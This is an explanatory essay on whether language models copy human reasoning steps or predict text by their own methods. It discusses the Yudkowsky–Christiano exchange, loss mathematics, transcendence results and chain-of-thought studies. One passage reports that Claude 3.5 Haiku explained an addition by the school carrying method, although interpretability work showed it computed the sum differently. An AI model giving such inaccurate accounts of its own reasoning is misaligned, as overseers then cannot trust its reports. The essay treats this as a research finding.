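# Do pretrained language models copy human reasoning steps or predict text by other means?

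## The two views and what separates them

A large language model is a neural network that estimates what is likely to come next in a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such networks. Their developers first train the network to predict an enormous body of writing, most of it by people. After this training, the network can translate, write software and solve mathematical problems, though nobody programmed it to do these things.

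Researchers disagree about how pretrained language models do their useful work. According to the imitation view, a model mostly reproduces steps that people take. Its training text contains many examples of people reasoning in writing, so it learns to write out the same kinds of steps, which help it for the same reason they help people. According to the predictor view, a model mostly uses its own methods, which training shaped for predicting text and which need not resemble human thought at all. If a model relies mostly on copied steps, its written reasoning should be a fair guide to how it reaches its answers, and its abilities might stay near human ones for some time. If it doesn't, there is little reason to expect either.

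### How a model learns to predict, and how it writes

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and gives the network a number for each. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann's *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. The network converts each number into a vector, a long list of values that can represent shades of meaning. It then passes the vectors through a fixed series of layers, which adjust each vector based on the ones before it. The vector for "bat" may at first reflect both the animal and the sport, then lose the animal meaning if "baseball" appeared earlier in the text. After the last layer, the network gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One run through the layers, which predicts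 one next token, is called a forward pass.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, consists of making such predictions on existing text and scoring them. At each position the training program looks up the token that really came next and takes minus the logarithm of the probability the network had given it. The average over all N positions is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

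Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the network gave it based on the earlier tokens. Suppose the text is "The rain fell on the roof" and the network gave "roof" a probability of 0.5. With natural logarithms, the loss at that position is about 0.69. If the network had given "roof" a probability of only 0.05, the loss would have been about 3.0. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's billions of parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. A model with only this training is called a base model.

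The loss depends only on the probabilities a network assigns. Two networks that give "roof" a probability of 0.5 get the same score even if their calculations are completely different, so people can disagree about how the networks reach their predictions.

A base model takes a text and returns a probability for each token that could come next. After "The rain fell on the", it might give 0.5 to "roof", 0.1 to "windows", and much smaller values to thousands of other tokens. A short, separate piece of code then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Researchers call the drawing step sampling. It turns the model's prediction of what a person would have written next into the next token of the model's own text.

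A language model uses the same number of layers in every forward pass, whether the next token is an easy "of" or the answer to a hard sum. If it answers without writing any steps first, it has to do all the work within that fixed depth. A chain of thought gets around this limit because each token of the intermediate steps becomes part of the input to later passes. The model can then use earlier results, much as a person doing accounts can refer back to figures on paper.

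Almost nobody uses a base model directly. It may well follow a question with another question, because many web pages contain lists of questions. Developers therefore add post-training, which is all the training after pretraining. Keller and Eisenmann describe three common forms. In instruction tuning, the model trains on examples of requests and suitable responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and further training makes it produce the kind they prefer more often. In the third form, developers train "reasoning" models to produce a long chain of thought before they respond, often through reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, where the model is rewarded when a program or proof checker confirms its answer.

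### Yudkowsky's claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the best-known statement of the predictor view, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, on 8 April 2023, less than four weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT, short for "generative pretrained transformer", is OpenAI's name for its models, but Yudkowsky used it for all models of this type. He argued against the idea that a network trained on human writing can become no more capable than the humans who did the writing. One commenter under the post reported hearing this idea from skilled Google engineers, who said that even very large networks would have to stop at human-level intelligence because the internet is itself human-level.

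Yudkowsky replies that predicting a text can be harder than producing it was. He compares the model to an actress who knows a man well enough to predict his mistakes. She can play him, mistakes included, without being as error-prone as he is.

He drew two conclusions. The first was that the training task does not limit a model to human-level ability, because the task remains difficult beyond that level. The second was that "it would be surprising" if GPTs "ended up thinking the way humans do", because their task differs from the task of being a person and, in his judgement, is harder. A reader could accept the first conclusion and still doubt the second, since a network might use human methods at first and replace them later, or use them only for some tasks.

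### Christiano's question

Paul Christiano replied to the post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He then ran the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and was first author of a 2017 paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback. He agreed with Yudkowsky on nearly everything, but asked whether the model's most useful thinking happens "in order to" predict a person's words or "via" such predictions. He said the loss function alone does not settle this.

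A physics textbook might state a problem and print the answer underneath. A model could predict that answer by solving the problem somewhere in its layers, using whatever method training produced, and then giving its result a high probability because textbooks usually print correct answers. This is the "in order to" case, in which the model thinks in order to predict.

Now suppose the book prints a worked solution between the problem and the answer. The model may be unable to go straight from the problem to the answer, but it can predict and sample the first line a physicist would write, then the second line given the first, and so on down to the result. This is the "via" case, in which the model gets the right answer by predicting what a person would write. Christiano's explanation, the core of the imitation view, is that the model has copied useful steps, and they yield correct conclusions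 "for the same reasons they produce correct conclusions when executed by humans".

He proposed a comparison that could, at least in principle, measure the difference. The experimenter asks the model to predict the outcome of a news story directly, then asks it to predict a human who is thinking step by step about what will happen next in that story, and checks which forecast is better.

An invented story begins, "Drivers at the city's bus company voted on Tuesday on the latest pay offer." The direct forecast comes from comparing the probabilities the model gives to continuations in which the drivers accept and those in which they refuse. The other forecast uses the same opening but adds a person who thinks aloud about it. The model predicts that person's reasoning token by token, ending with the forecast: the union had recommended the offer, but members rejected the last two by wide margins,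 and prices have risen since, so a refusal looks likelier.

If the reasoned forecasts are better than the direct ones, the improvement exists only because the model can predict a person reasoning. Christiano calls this part of the model's ability causally downstream of predicting what a human would say next. The ability the model shows in the direct forecast is upstream, since it is there before any human reasoning appears in the text. The comparison therefore shows how much of the ability is downstream, and that share could differ a great deal between questions about bus strikes and long division problems.

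Christiano offered the comparison as a thought experiment and did not report testing it. He thought the direct forecast would be smarter in some ways, because a model has a lot of tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack. (In the invented story, the word "latest" may well be a clue, since a network that has processed millions of news reports could have learned how reporters tend to use it before a refusal.) He thought the reasoned forecast would be smarter in other ways, and he expected that models would be most useful for most economically important tasks when they imitated human steps.

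Even if a model forecasts more accurately after writing out an analysis, the human reasoning steps may not be the cause. Writing the analysis gives the model many more forward passes before it answers, and part of the gain could come from that extra computation, regardless of what words it writes. Crediting the human steps requires evidence that their content matters.

### What Christiano concedes

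The two men agree on several points. Christiano wrote that it is best to think of GPT as a predictor, that one should expect it to think in ways very unlike humans, and that in the limit it would become much smarter than a human. People often associate the imitation view with a model that first works out who is writing and then simulates that person. In a second comment, Christiano wrote that this is probably not how GPT works, even if much of its ability does come from copying the way people think.

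The limit Christiano mentions is a model that predicts text about as well as possible. He thought such a model would have to be smart to predict what people say, but would gain nothing from following their reasoning steps except the tiny bit of extra computation that writing them provides. Before writing the first word, it would have worked out anything a person could work out on paper. Christiano therefore grants that Yudkowsky is right about the limit, and they disagree about the models that come before it. Christiano expected AI to transform the world well before any model came near the limit, and whether those earlier models copy human reasoning steps would remain an empirical question.

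An argument about perfect prediction therefore cannot establish which view is correct for a particular model, and one case in which copying human reasoning steps works does not show that copying will stay useful as models improve.

Some of the apparent conflict also comes from different meanings of "imitation". In machine learning, the word often refers to training a system to predict what a demonstrator does next. Christiano guessed that more than half the time, people who talk about imitation have GPT-type models in mind. By that definition, every base model is an imitator and Yudkowsky's title would be wrong. The imitation view makes a stronger claim, about where a trained model's ability comes from.

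The word "predictor" is also ambiguous, since it can describe either the training task or the model itself. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that the post argues that the training task is prediction, while its title makes the further, debatable claim that the model is a predictor. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, similarly criticizes people who rely too heavily on the phrase "next-token predictor". It argues that humans predict sense data at the same level at which an AI predicts tokens, and few people would take that as an explanation of how humans do arithmetic. The complaint is fair. The predictor view is interesting only as a claim about the method a model uses, so it needs evidence about that method.

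### Output, written steps and internal computation

A model can resemble a person in its output (the answer or text it ends up with), in the steps it writes out, or in its internal computation (what the layers do during a forward pass). It can be human-like in one of these ways and not in another, but people who say that a model "thinks like us", or that it doesn't, often don't say which they mean.

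A language model can give the same answer as a person but compute it differently. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal computation of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model answered 95. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones column and carrying the 1. But the researchers found two paths working in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other computing its last digit exactly. Combining the two gave 95, the only number in the nineties that ends in 5. The model did not carry a digit or look up the whole sum in a memorised table.

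The model's output and explanation were both like a person's, but it computed the answer by neither the school method nor simple recall. Anthropic suggests that the model may learn to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people wrote, which are common in its training text. People do not write down what happens when they add in their heads, so the model had to find its own way to add.

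Christiano's claim concerns steps that a model writes on the way to an answer, so this example does not refute it. Claude described carrying only after it had given the answer, so the description cannot have helped produce it. If Claude had first written that 6 and 9 make 15 and that the 1 carries over, those tokens would have been part of its input when it worked out the tens digit, and the school method might have helped produce the answer. The example does show that a model's human-sounding account of a calculation is poor evidence that the model performed that calculation.

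Cognitive scientists face a similar difficulty in studying people, and many of them use a scheme that David Marr published in 1982. Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure and representations it uses to solve it, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the scheme to language models, where the lowest level consists of the network's weights and units. Yudkowsky starts at Marr's top level, with the problem a model is trained to solve, and draws a conclusion about the procedure, one level down. The dispute is over this inference, because many procedures can solve the same problem.

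Inferring a procedure from behaviour is also risky. People whose behaviour fits the rules of logic may not be applying anything like those rules in their heads. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that neural networks undermine much of the evidence that people do, because the networks behave similarly without having such rules built in. This is a problem for both views, because how humans think is itself partly unknown, so any comparison of internal computations is uncertain on the human side as well. The imitation view has a firmer basis for comparison when it covers only written steps, because people's written reasoning can at least be inspected.

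### Which evidence bears on what

Researchers can compare a model's answers and errors with people's, but a close match is weak evidence about how the model produced its answers, as the sum of 36 and 59 shows. To test whether written steps affect the answer, they can compare direct answers with answers given after a chain of thought, or alter the steps and see whether the answer changes. To investigate where the steps came from, they can search the training text.

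Studying the internal computation requires looking inside the network. Keller and Eisenmann sort the methods by Marr's levels. Recording when single artificial neurons respond belongs to the level of physical parts, while tracing circuits, groups of components that together carry out a calculation, aims to identify the procedure. These tools are still crude. Anthropic says its own tools capture only a fraction of the computation, even on short, simple prompts, and that understanding the result for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort.

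It also matters which model the evidence comes from. Yudkowsky and Christiano were arguing about the effects of learning to predict text, so base models provide the cleanest test, but Claude 3.5 Haiku had been through post-training. The reviewer who objected to Yudkowsky's title also said the topic was losing relevance because developers were adding human feedback, synthetic data and other techniques to prediction, and called the question of a model trained purely on human text "academic in 2024". *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article about that year's International AI Safety Report, says that improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training. A heavily post-trained model still gets its initial reasoning steps from pretraining, but a reward for correct answers does not require those steps to resemble anything a person would write, so its chain of thought may have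 drifted from its human originals.

Neither view is meant to explain everything a model does. Christiano's claim was about "some significant part" of a model's ability, and he thought direct prediction was better at some things. Yudkowsky's claim that GPTs would not end up thinking as humans do is compatible with their using some human techniques. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher who criticised Yudkowsky's reasoning in the same thread, pointed out that networks and brains both have to predict with limited resources. He added that differences in those limits and in architecture can lead a network either to think as a person would or to predict a person's words by very inhuman means.

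A single answer can combine human steps with other methods. A model multiplying two long numbers might write out the rows as a schoolbook does, but do each small sum within a row using the parallel paths that Anthropic found. The two views would then differ over how much of the model's success comes from the human layout and how much from the network's own way of doing the sums.

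## What the training objective does and does not imply

Yudkowsky drew both of his conclusions from the pretraining task. The cross-entropy loss defines that task, and simple mathematics about the loss settles part of the argument.

### The two parts of the loss

Let p stand for the probabilities with which people continue a given text, and q for the probabilities a model gives. The average loss over many continuations is

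H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

where H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)], and the sums run over every token x that could come next.

The first term, the entropy, measures how much writers' choice of next word varies at that point. Suppose that after "The rain fell on the", half of all writers put "roof" and half put "windows". The entropy is then log 2, or 0.693, and no model can have a lower average loss, because nothing in the text so far determines which word comes next. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss that results when the model's probabilities differ from the writers'. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. A model that gave "roof" 0.8 and "windows" 0.2 would have an average loss of 0.916, of which 0.693 is entropy and 0.223 is divergence.

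Training can reduce only the divergence. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) calls this the reducible loss and reports that it falls smoothly, as a power law, when developers use more computation for training. But a single loss score doesn't show how much of the loss is reducible. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that a high loss on one word might reflect either real variety among writers or a poor model, and that one would have to ask people to find out which.

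The entropy also drops as the model gets more preceding text. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) estimated the rate from curves fitted to a collection of short stories and a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each doubling of the preceding text removes about a fifth of the remaining gap between the entropy and its long-run floor in the stories, and about a sixth in the articles. So a word that is hard to predict from the last sentence may be quite predictable from the last fifty pages, for a reader able to use them.

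### What a perfect score would guarantee

The probability a model gives to a whole text is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn:

q(x₁, …, x_T) = q(x₁) × q(x₂ | x₁) × … × q(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Taking logarithms turns the product of next-token probabilities into a sum, so the total next-token loss on a text equals minus the log probability of the whole text. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), which applies language-model methods to particle physics, sets out this equivalence. A model with zero divergence at every position would therefore give each text the probability with which people produce it. Text sampled from such a model would contain sound proofs, unsound proofs and typing errors in the same proportions as human text. This match is guaranteed only after openings that people actually write, because the loss does not constrain the model's probabilities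 after any other opening.

Real models have a divergence above zero, and it accumulates over a text. The divergence for a whole text is the sum of the average divergences at its tokens, so 0.01 per token becomes 10 over a thousand tokens. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post relayed AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument that each sampled token takes a model a little further from the human text it learned from. The commenter gave the example of ChatGPT's chess analysis in 2023, which would wrongly state that a player had captured the queen and then continue as if this were true. Another commenter replied that people also make such mistakes and then fix them, and that ChatGPT could do the same. The first commenter had tried to get ChatGPT to correct itself, mostly without success.

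Even a perfect score would be very little evidence of how a model computes its probabilities, since the loss depends only on the probabilities themselves. There is one narrow exception, which concerns how models compare with each other. A standard language model ends by comparing a final vector for the text so far with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors are varied enough to span the space, the final vectors of one must be a linear transformation of the other's. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that this guarantee fails when the probabilities are only close. They made a second model from a first by shuffling the directions of its token vectors and moving the final vectors to follow. As they lengthened the token vectors,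 both models put nearly all their probability on the same token each time, and the divergence between them shrank towards zero, but their final vectors stayed as far from a linear match as before.

Nielsen and colleagues also found image classifiers that performed about equally well with quite dissimilar representations, although wider networks had more similar representations in their synthetic tests. At best, real language models get close to the minimum without reaching it. The exact result constrains only the last step of the computation and implies nothing about earlier layers or brains.

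### When predicting is harder than writing

The case against a human ceiling is based on the fact that people need not write things down in the order they worked them out. Yudkowsky imagined a list on the internet in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. An author picks 89 and 97, does one multiplication, and writes "8633, 89, 97". The predictor receives 8633 first and has to find the factors to give "89" a high probability. Trying the primes in order would take 24 divisions.

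Suppose that the authors of such a list choose at random among the 300 pairs of different primes below 100 and always write the smaller prime first. The entropy of a line is log 300, about 5.70, in whatever order the numbers appear. If the primes come first, all of that falls on the primes, and the product adds nothing for a model that can multiply. If the product comes first, the 5.70 falls on the product, and the primes add nothing for a model that can factorise. Both orders have the same minimum loss, but reaching it takes much more work in the second, and the difference grows rapidly with the size of the primes. (Yudkowsky did not expect any GPT to manage it for large ones.)

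Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, tested a network on rule 30, a simple recipe for updating a row of binary cells that is easy to run forwards and, mathematicians believe, hard to run backwards. The network reached the minimum loss when it had to predict the final row from the starting row, but remained above the minimum when it had to predict the starting row from the final one.

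Yudkowsky's second example was a page that lists hashes before the texts they were made from. A hash function turns a text into a short string, and is easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse. Whoever writes the page starts with the texts and can easily hash them, but a model predicting the page would have to reverse the function to get each text from its hash. Yudkowsky contrasted this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce samples that a second network cannot tell from real ones. A GAN could invent a text, hash it, and print the hash first. Christiano objected that a GAN that has to continue a given text faces an even harder task than GPT does. That seems right, so the contrast applies only to generators that can make up the hash as well.

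Codes and primes are a tiny part of the internet, but much of it reports things that happened. Researchers write the results section of a paper after seeing how the experiment turned out, and they may have had no idea beforehand. A model that reads the methods section has to predict the result. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of doctors writing case histories of a new disease that none of them understands, in which a bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever. To predict the fever reliably, a model would need something like a theory of the disease, which the doctors never had. Finzi and colleagues quote a similar example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, about the page of a murder mystery that names the culprit. A reader has to deduce the name, but the author may have chosen the murderer before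 planting the clues.

These examples work only if the earlier text contains the relevant information. If an experiment's outcome depends on something the methods section omits, even the best possible predictor can only assign probabilities to the possible results, because the text leaves some uncertainty (entropy) that no predictor can remove.

In experiments, trained networks have learned methods that the source of their data never used. In one of Finzi and colleagues' tests, a program generated sequences of symbols from a table of transition probabilities, and the network saw the table with some of the entries missing. The network learned to use the entries it had and to estimate the others from the sequence so far, although the program did no estimating. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) reports something similar for sequences in which each number comes from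 multiplying the previous one, adding a constant and taking the remainder after division by a modulus m. Networks that learned to predict the sequences had learned to factorise m, which the generator never does. These experiments used small networks and artificial data, so they show that training on prediction can produce such methods, but not how often training on human text does.

Yudkowsky pointed out that mistakes, too, can be harder to predict than to make. A pupil who always forgets to carry writes 85 for 36 + 59 just by omitting a step. A predictor has to work out from the pupil's earlier answers which step is missing and what the sum comes to without it. If the next pupil does carry, it has to predict 95. To achieve a low loss across the whole class, the predictor therefore needs more than any one pupil does. It needs the correct method, all the common faulty ones, and some way to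 tell who uses which.

### A predictor that matches neither author

What a model should predict when it cannot tell who is writing is a question with an exact answer. Suppose that two people write answer sheets. The careful one gets 99% of answers right and the careless one 60%, and a sheet is equally likely to come from either. The first three answers on a sheet are right. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the careful author wrote it is

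0.5 × 0.99³ / (0.5 × 0.99³ + 0.5 × 0.60³) ≈ 0.82

and the probability that the fourth answer is right is

0.82 × 0.99 + 0.18 × 0.60 ≈ 0.92

Predicting 0.92 gives the lowest loss, even though neither author is right 92% of the time. Over many sheets that begin with three right answers, a model that gave the fourth answer a 0.92 probability of being right would have an average loss of about 0.28 on that answer. Using the careful author's 0.99 would raise the average to 0.38, because the loss on the occasional wrong answer would be much larger. Using the careless author's 0.60 would raise it to 0.54.

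If the fourth answer is wrong, the probability that the careful author is writing falls from 0.82 to 0.10, and the predicted chance of a right fifth answer falls to 0.64. The prediction falls because the estimate of who is writing has changed, while each author's accuracy has stayed the same. Neither author needs to make this estimate, but researchers have since measured such estimates inside trained networks.

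Sampling hides much of this. When a model with these probabilities writes a whole sheet, each sampled answer becomes evidence about the later ones, so the estimate soon settles on one author or the other and the finished sheet looks as if one person wrote it.

### Whether the output can beat the authors

A model that samples from these probabilities gets about 80% of its answers right, which is worse than the careful author. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Transcendence*. If every author is equally likely to have answered any given question, a model that matches the data perfectly and samples from its unmodified probabilities cannot outscore the best author.

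The model can make fewer mistakes than the two authors it learned from if the developer lowers the temperature, a setting in the sampling code that makes likely tokens likelier. At a temperature near zero, the code always picks the most probable token, which in effect takes a majority vote of the authors' answers. Both authors are right more often than wrong, so the right answer is always the most probable one, and the model makes no mistakes.

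Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained networks to predict the moves in games between players rated no higher than a set limit. With limits of 1000 and 1300, the networks played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. A third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not play better than those players, and Zhang and colleagues link this to a lack of variety in its data. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with invented facts, simulating 100 authors who each had only 20% of the facts right and made independent errors. A small language model trained on their writing got over 80% right.

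Abreu and colleagues describe two other ways a model could outperform an individual author. People tend to write about what they know, so a model can learn law mostly from lawyers. It may also combine facts that no single author knew together. But voting and specialisation pool knowledge that people already have, and a rating of 1500 is far below the best human play. These results show that a model can outperform the individual authors it learned from, but they don't show how much better it could get.

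A commenter on Yudkowsky's post, titotal, argued that a future GPT trained on every human chess game would learn to play like Magnus Carlsen but would still lose badly to the chess program Stockfish. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give the outcome before the events. He said that if a good enough predictor were trained on games that name the winner first, a prompt stating that White wins could produce superhuman play.

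On this point titotal seems to have the stronger argument, at least for a model that reaches the minimum loss. Its games under that heading would have the same distribution as the human games that White won, including the many that White won because Black blundered. But a person who predicts blunders well has to see more on the board than the person who makes them. The argument about primes, diseases and pupils concerns the ability that prediction requires, not the quality of the text produced, and Yudkowsky is right about that ability. A model past the level of the best human writer can still improve its predictions, and its loss falls when it does.

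### What the difficulty of the task leaves open

The loss may reward an ability that no trained model ever acquires. Christiano's example was a version of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a standard cipher. Playing this game perfectly requires breaking the cipher, so in one sense it is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But if you train a player and it wins 33% of the time, it is guessing, and you learn nothing interesting about it from the difficulty of perfect play.

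In the same game, the encrypted message determines the move, so the entropy term of the loss is zero. A player who gives each move a probability of one third has a divergence of log 3, or 1.10, and training could leave the divergence at that level indefinitely. Christiano thought that GPT-4 was far from the limit of its own task, and that reaching GPT-4's loss was probably easier than doing what humans do as well as they do it. One reply was that Yudkowsky's post was for people who had never noticed that the limit lies above human level. That is a fair defence of the post, but it doesn't answer Christiano's point about actual models.

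Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, give a practical example of such a limit. They trained networks on a harder family of random number generators, which includes the default generator in the widely used software library NumPy. The networks learned to predict even some generators that published attacks had not covered. But the number of outputs a network had to see before it could reliably predict the next one grew as half the square root of the modulus. At the largest modulus they tried, 2²², a network needed about a thousand outputs. NumPy's version has a 128-bit state, and if the same trend held, a network would need about nine quintillion.

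Yudkowsky had called it "naked mathematical truth" that GPT's training task is harder than being a human. Kulveit objected to the comparison, replying that human brains also work partly by predicting sensory input, and that this task has no upper limit either. A friend of his had analysed collision data that led to the detection of the Higgs boson, which required a human brain to hold a predictive model of particle collisions and the detectors that record them. To predict sensory input perfectly, a brain would have to understand everything in the observable universe that can be understood. Yudkowsky was therefore comparing perfect text prediction with the ordinary performance of human brains.

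Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the more modest claim that being human is not enough to solve GPT's task. Kulveit agreed that training on human text does not limit a model to human-level ability. He still thought it was invalid to infer a different way of thinking from a harder task. The more modest claim does not make that inference valid.

His own account starts from the limited resources of brains and networks. What either learns depends on which improvements in prediction require few resources. People have every incentive to foresee winning lottery numbers, but they can't, so we can't infer anything about how they think from that incentive. He divides human errors into random ones, which a sensible predictor would not try to foresee, and systematic ones. The simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to run the process that produced it. For the pupil who forgets to carry,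 that means adding column by column and leaving out the carry. In such cases, training to predict text pushes a network toward reasoning as a person does.

### From the training task to the trained model

One reviewer objected that Yudkowsky's title goes further than his argument and called this a motte-and-bailey, in which someone advances a bold claim and defends a safer one when challenged. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that the post is about what the loss rewards, and that the loss keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. This reply supports the claim that the training objective sets no ceiling at human ability, but not the stronger claim in the title. The reviewer also argued that whether GPTs think differently should depend on whether their task is different, and hardly at all on whether it is harder. For example, a doctor who has read ten thousand case histories can predict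 more than one who has read ten, but may well reason in the same way.

In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander argues that people and AIs both come out of several nested processes, and that we should not describe the product of one process in terms that belong to another. He was answering readers of Kelsey Piper's article in The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, who had said that post-training only adds layers to a machine that basically predicts tokens.

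The outermost process that shaped people is evolution, which selected for survival and reproduction. Evolution could not store everything useful in the genome, so it produced brains that learn. According to a theory called predictive coding, they learn largely by predicting their next sensory input. That learning builds a model of the world, including facts such as that tigers pounce, and the model runs on neurons in ways nobody fully understands. For AIs, the companies that build them take the place of evolution, and next-token prediction takes the place of predicting sensory input. A person working on a sum is not thinking about reproduction, even though evolution selected for it, and Alexander sees no more reason to suppose that an AI doing the sum is thinking about tokens.

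Alexander expects both language models and brains to look strange at the lowest level. Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, and found that it tracks its position with helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space. Alexander compares this with a study of brain cells that track a person's location using doughnut-shaped structures in a high-dimensional space.

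The argument works well against both the word "just" in "just a next-token predictor" and Yudkowsky's second conclusion. If the training process does not determine the method, it cannot make the method inhuman. The argument supports the imitation view less than it might appear to. Helices and doughnuts are both unfamiliar, but that doesn't make them alike, and Alexander accepts that the algorithms will differ in ways that might matter.

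*LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, a forum post of May 2023, makes the opposite case. A computer runs a short Python program by translating it into machine code and executing the instructions one by one. A programmer can often predict what the program will print without doing anything like this, so predicting a process well does not require a similar process. The post adds that imitation is still an effective way to predict in many domains. These two observations do not settle which method a model uses, and it could use imitation for the pupil's sums and something else for the bat farmer's fever.

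The training task therefore does not imply that GPTs think in non-human ways. A better argument for that conclusion, which Yudkowsky's post mentions almost in passing, is based on the network's limits. Much of the text on the internet took hours or days to write but shows only the finished result. A model has to predict each token of it in one forward pass, which Yudkowsky estimated at perhaps 200 serial steps for GPT-4. It cannot reproduce hours of drafting and revision in that many steps, so if it predicts the finished text well, it must use some shorter method. This argument does not apply when the text includes the author's working, as in the physics textbook with worked solutions.

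## Answering at once compared with writing out steps

Christiano compares a model's direct prediction with its prediction of a person thinking step by step. Researchers make a similar comparison when they ask a model the same questions twice, telling it once to answer immediately and once to reason first. The two comparisons match only loosely, because most of the models tested have had post-training and the prompt usually asks for reasoning without mentioning a person. Still, the difference between the two scores is a fair estimate of how much a model's success depends on text it has just written.

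In an early study, Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski gave OpenAI's models puzzles designed to catch people who answer on instinct. One puzzle asks how long lilies take to cover half a lake if they double every day and cover all of it in 10 days. The answer is 9 days, though 5 is tempting. *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down* (Reese, 2023) reports that GPT-3 solved fewer than 5% of such puzzles and never wrote out any steps. When the researchers added the sentence "Let's use algebra to solve this problem", the model wrote steps every time and solved about 30%. The share of instinctive wrong answers fell from about 80% to about 25%.

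Prompts of this kind were then fairly new. In 2022, Wei and colleagues popularised a version that includes a few questions with worked answers, and Kojima and colleagues used only the instruction to "think step by step".

### Why writing steps could help

In Christiano's explanation, GPT-3 may have copied a method that works. People solve the lily puzzle by going back one day from the full lake and halving the covered area. The same steps give a model the right answer because the lake was half covered the day before.

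The steps may also have given the network more serial computation, which is calculation where each stage depends on the result of the previous one. To answer "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", the model has to find Tesla's age before it can look up the element. If it answers directly, it may find the age only after the layers that could have used it have already run. If it first writes "Tesla died at 86", it can use all its layers to find radon. Any token that recorded the 86 would work, even one a person would not have written.

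A third possibility is that writing out steps gives the model better text to continue. Written steps are evidence of a careful author, as three right answers were on the answer sheets. A predictor should therefore give the right answer to the lily puzzle a higher probability after some steps, even if it doesn't use them in any other way.

All of these could contribute to a single answer, but an experimenter can test for each separately. If the gains come from better text, a careful style should improve answers about law or history as much as answers about algebra. If they come from serial computation, they should be largest where one result feeds into another. And if a model depends on the copied method, corrupting the steps should make its answers worse.

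### Which tasks gain

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT*, searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared writing out steps, called chain of thought (CoT), with answering directly. Writing out steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or finding the shortest route through a network), 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, models averaged 56.8% with written steps and 56.1% without.

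They then ran their own tests with 14 models and 20 sets of questions, and found much the same pattern. Writing out steps raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and up to 41.6 points on the harder problems in the MATH collection. It helped little or not at all on questions about common sense, language and reading comprehension. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, up to 95% of the improvement came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output.

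This is some evidence against the idea that models benefit mainly from continuing more careful text, since care should help outside mathematics too. The test isn't decisive, because developers had already trained these models to give considered answers, so asking them to reason may add little.

Sprague and colleagues also divided problem-solving into planning and execution. The model first wrote a plan for a word problem as a short Python program. Then either the model stated the result at once, the model worked through the program in writing, or a computer ran the program. On many of the datasets, the plan alone accounted for less than half of the improvement over a direct answer. Working through the plan step by step helped more, and having a computer run it usually helped most.

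Planning a solution to a word problem requires understanding the problem, while carrying out the plan mostly requires keeping track of intermediate results. The experiment therefore favours serial computation as the main source of the gain. It doesn't rule out copying, because people also keep track of intermediate results on paper, and the layouts they use are among the most heavily documented procedures in human writing.

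There were exceptions in both directions. Writing out steps improved scores for 10 of the 14 models on StrategyQA, whose questions were built to reward breaking a problem into parts. It also helped six models on MuSR, which includes murder mysteries where the solver has to check each suspect's motive, means and opportunity. MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts in sequence, showed no overall gain. These results measure the effect of prompting and predate most models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. That training may have changed how useful a model's steps are on softer questions.

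If the results are read as a version of Christiano's test, a model's ability at arithmetic and formal logic depends largely on the text it writes, while its common sense largely does not. The 2024 evidence supports Christiano's high expectations of imitated steps for calculation, but gives them little support for other tasks.

### Forecasts

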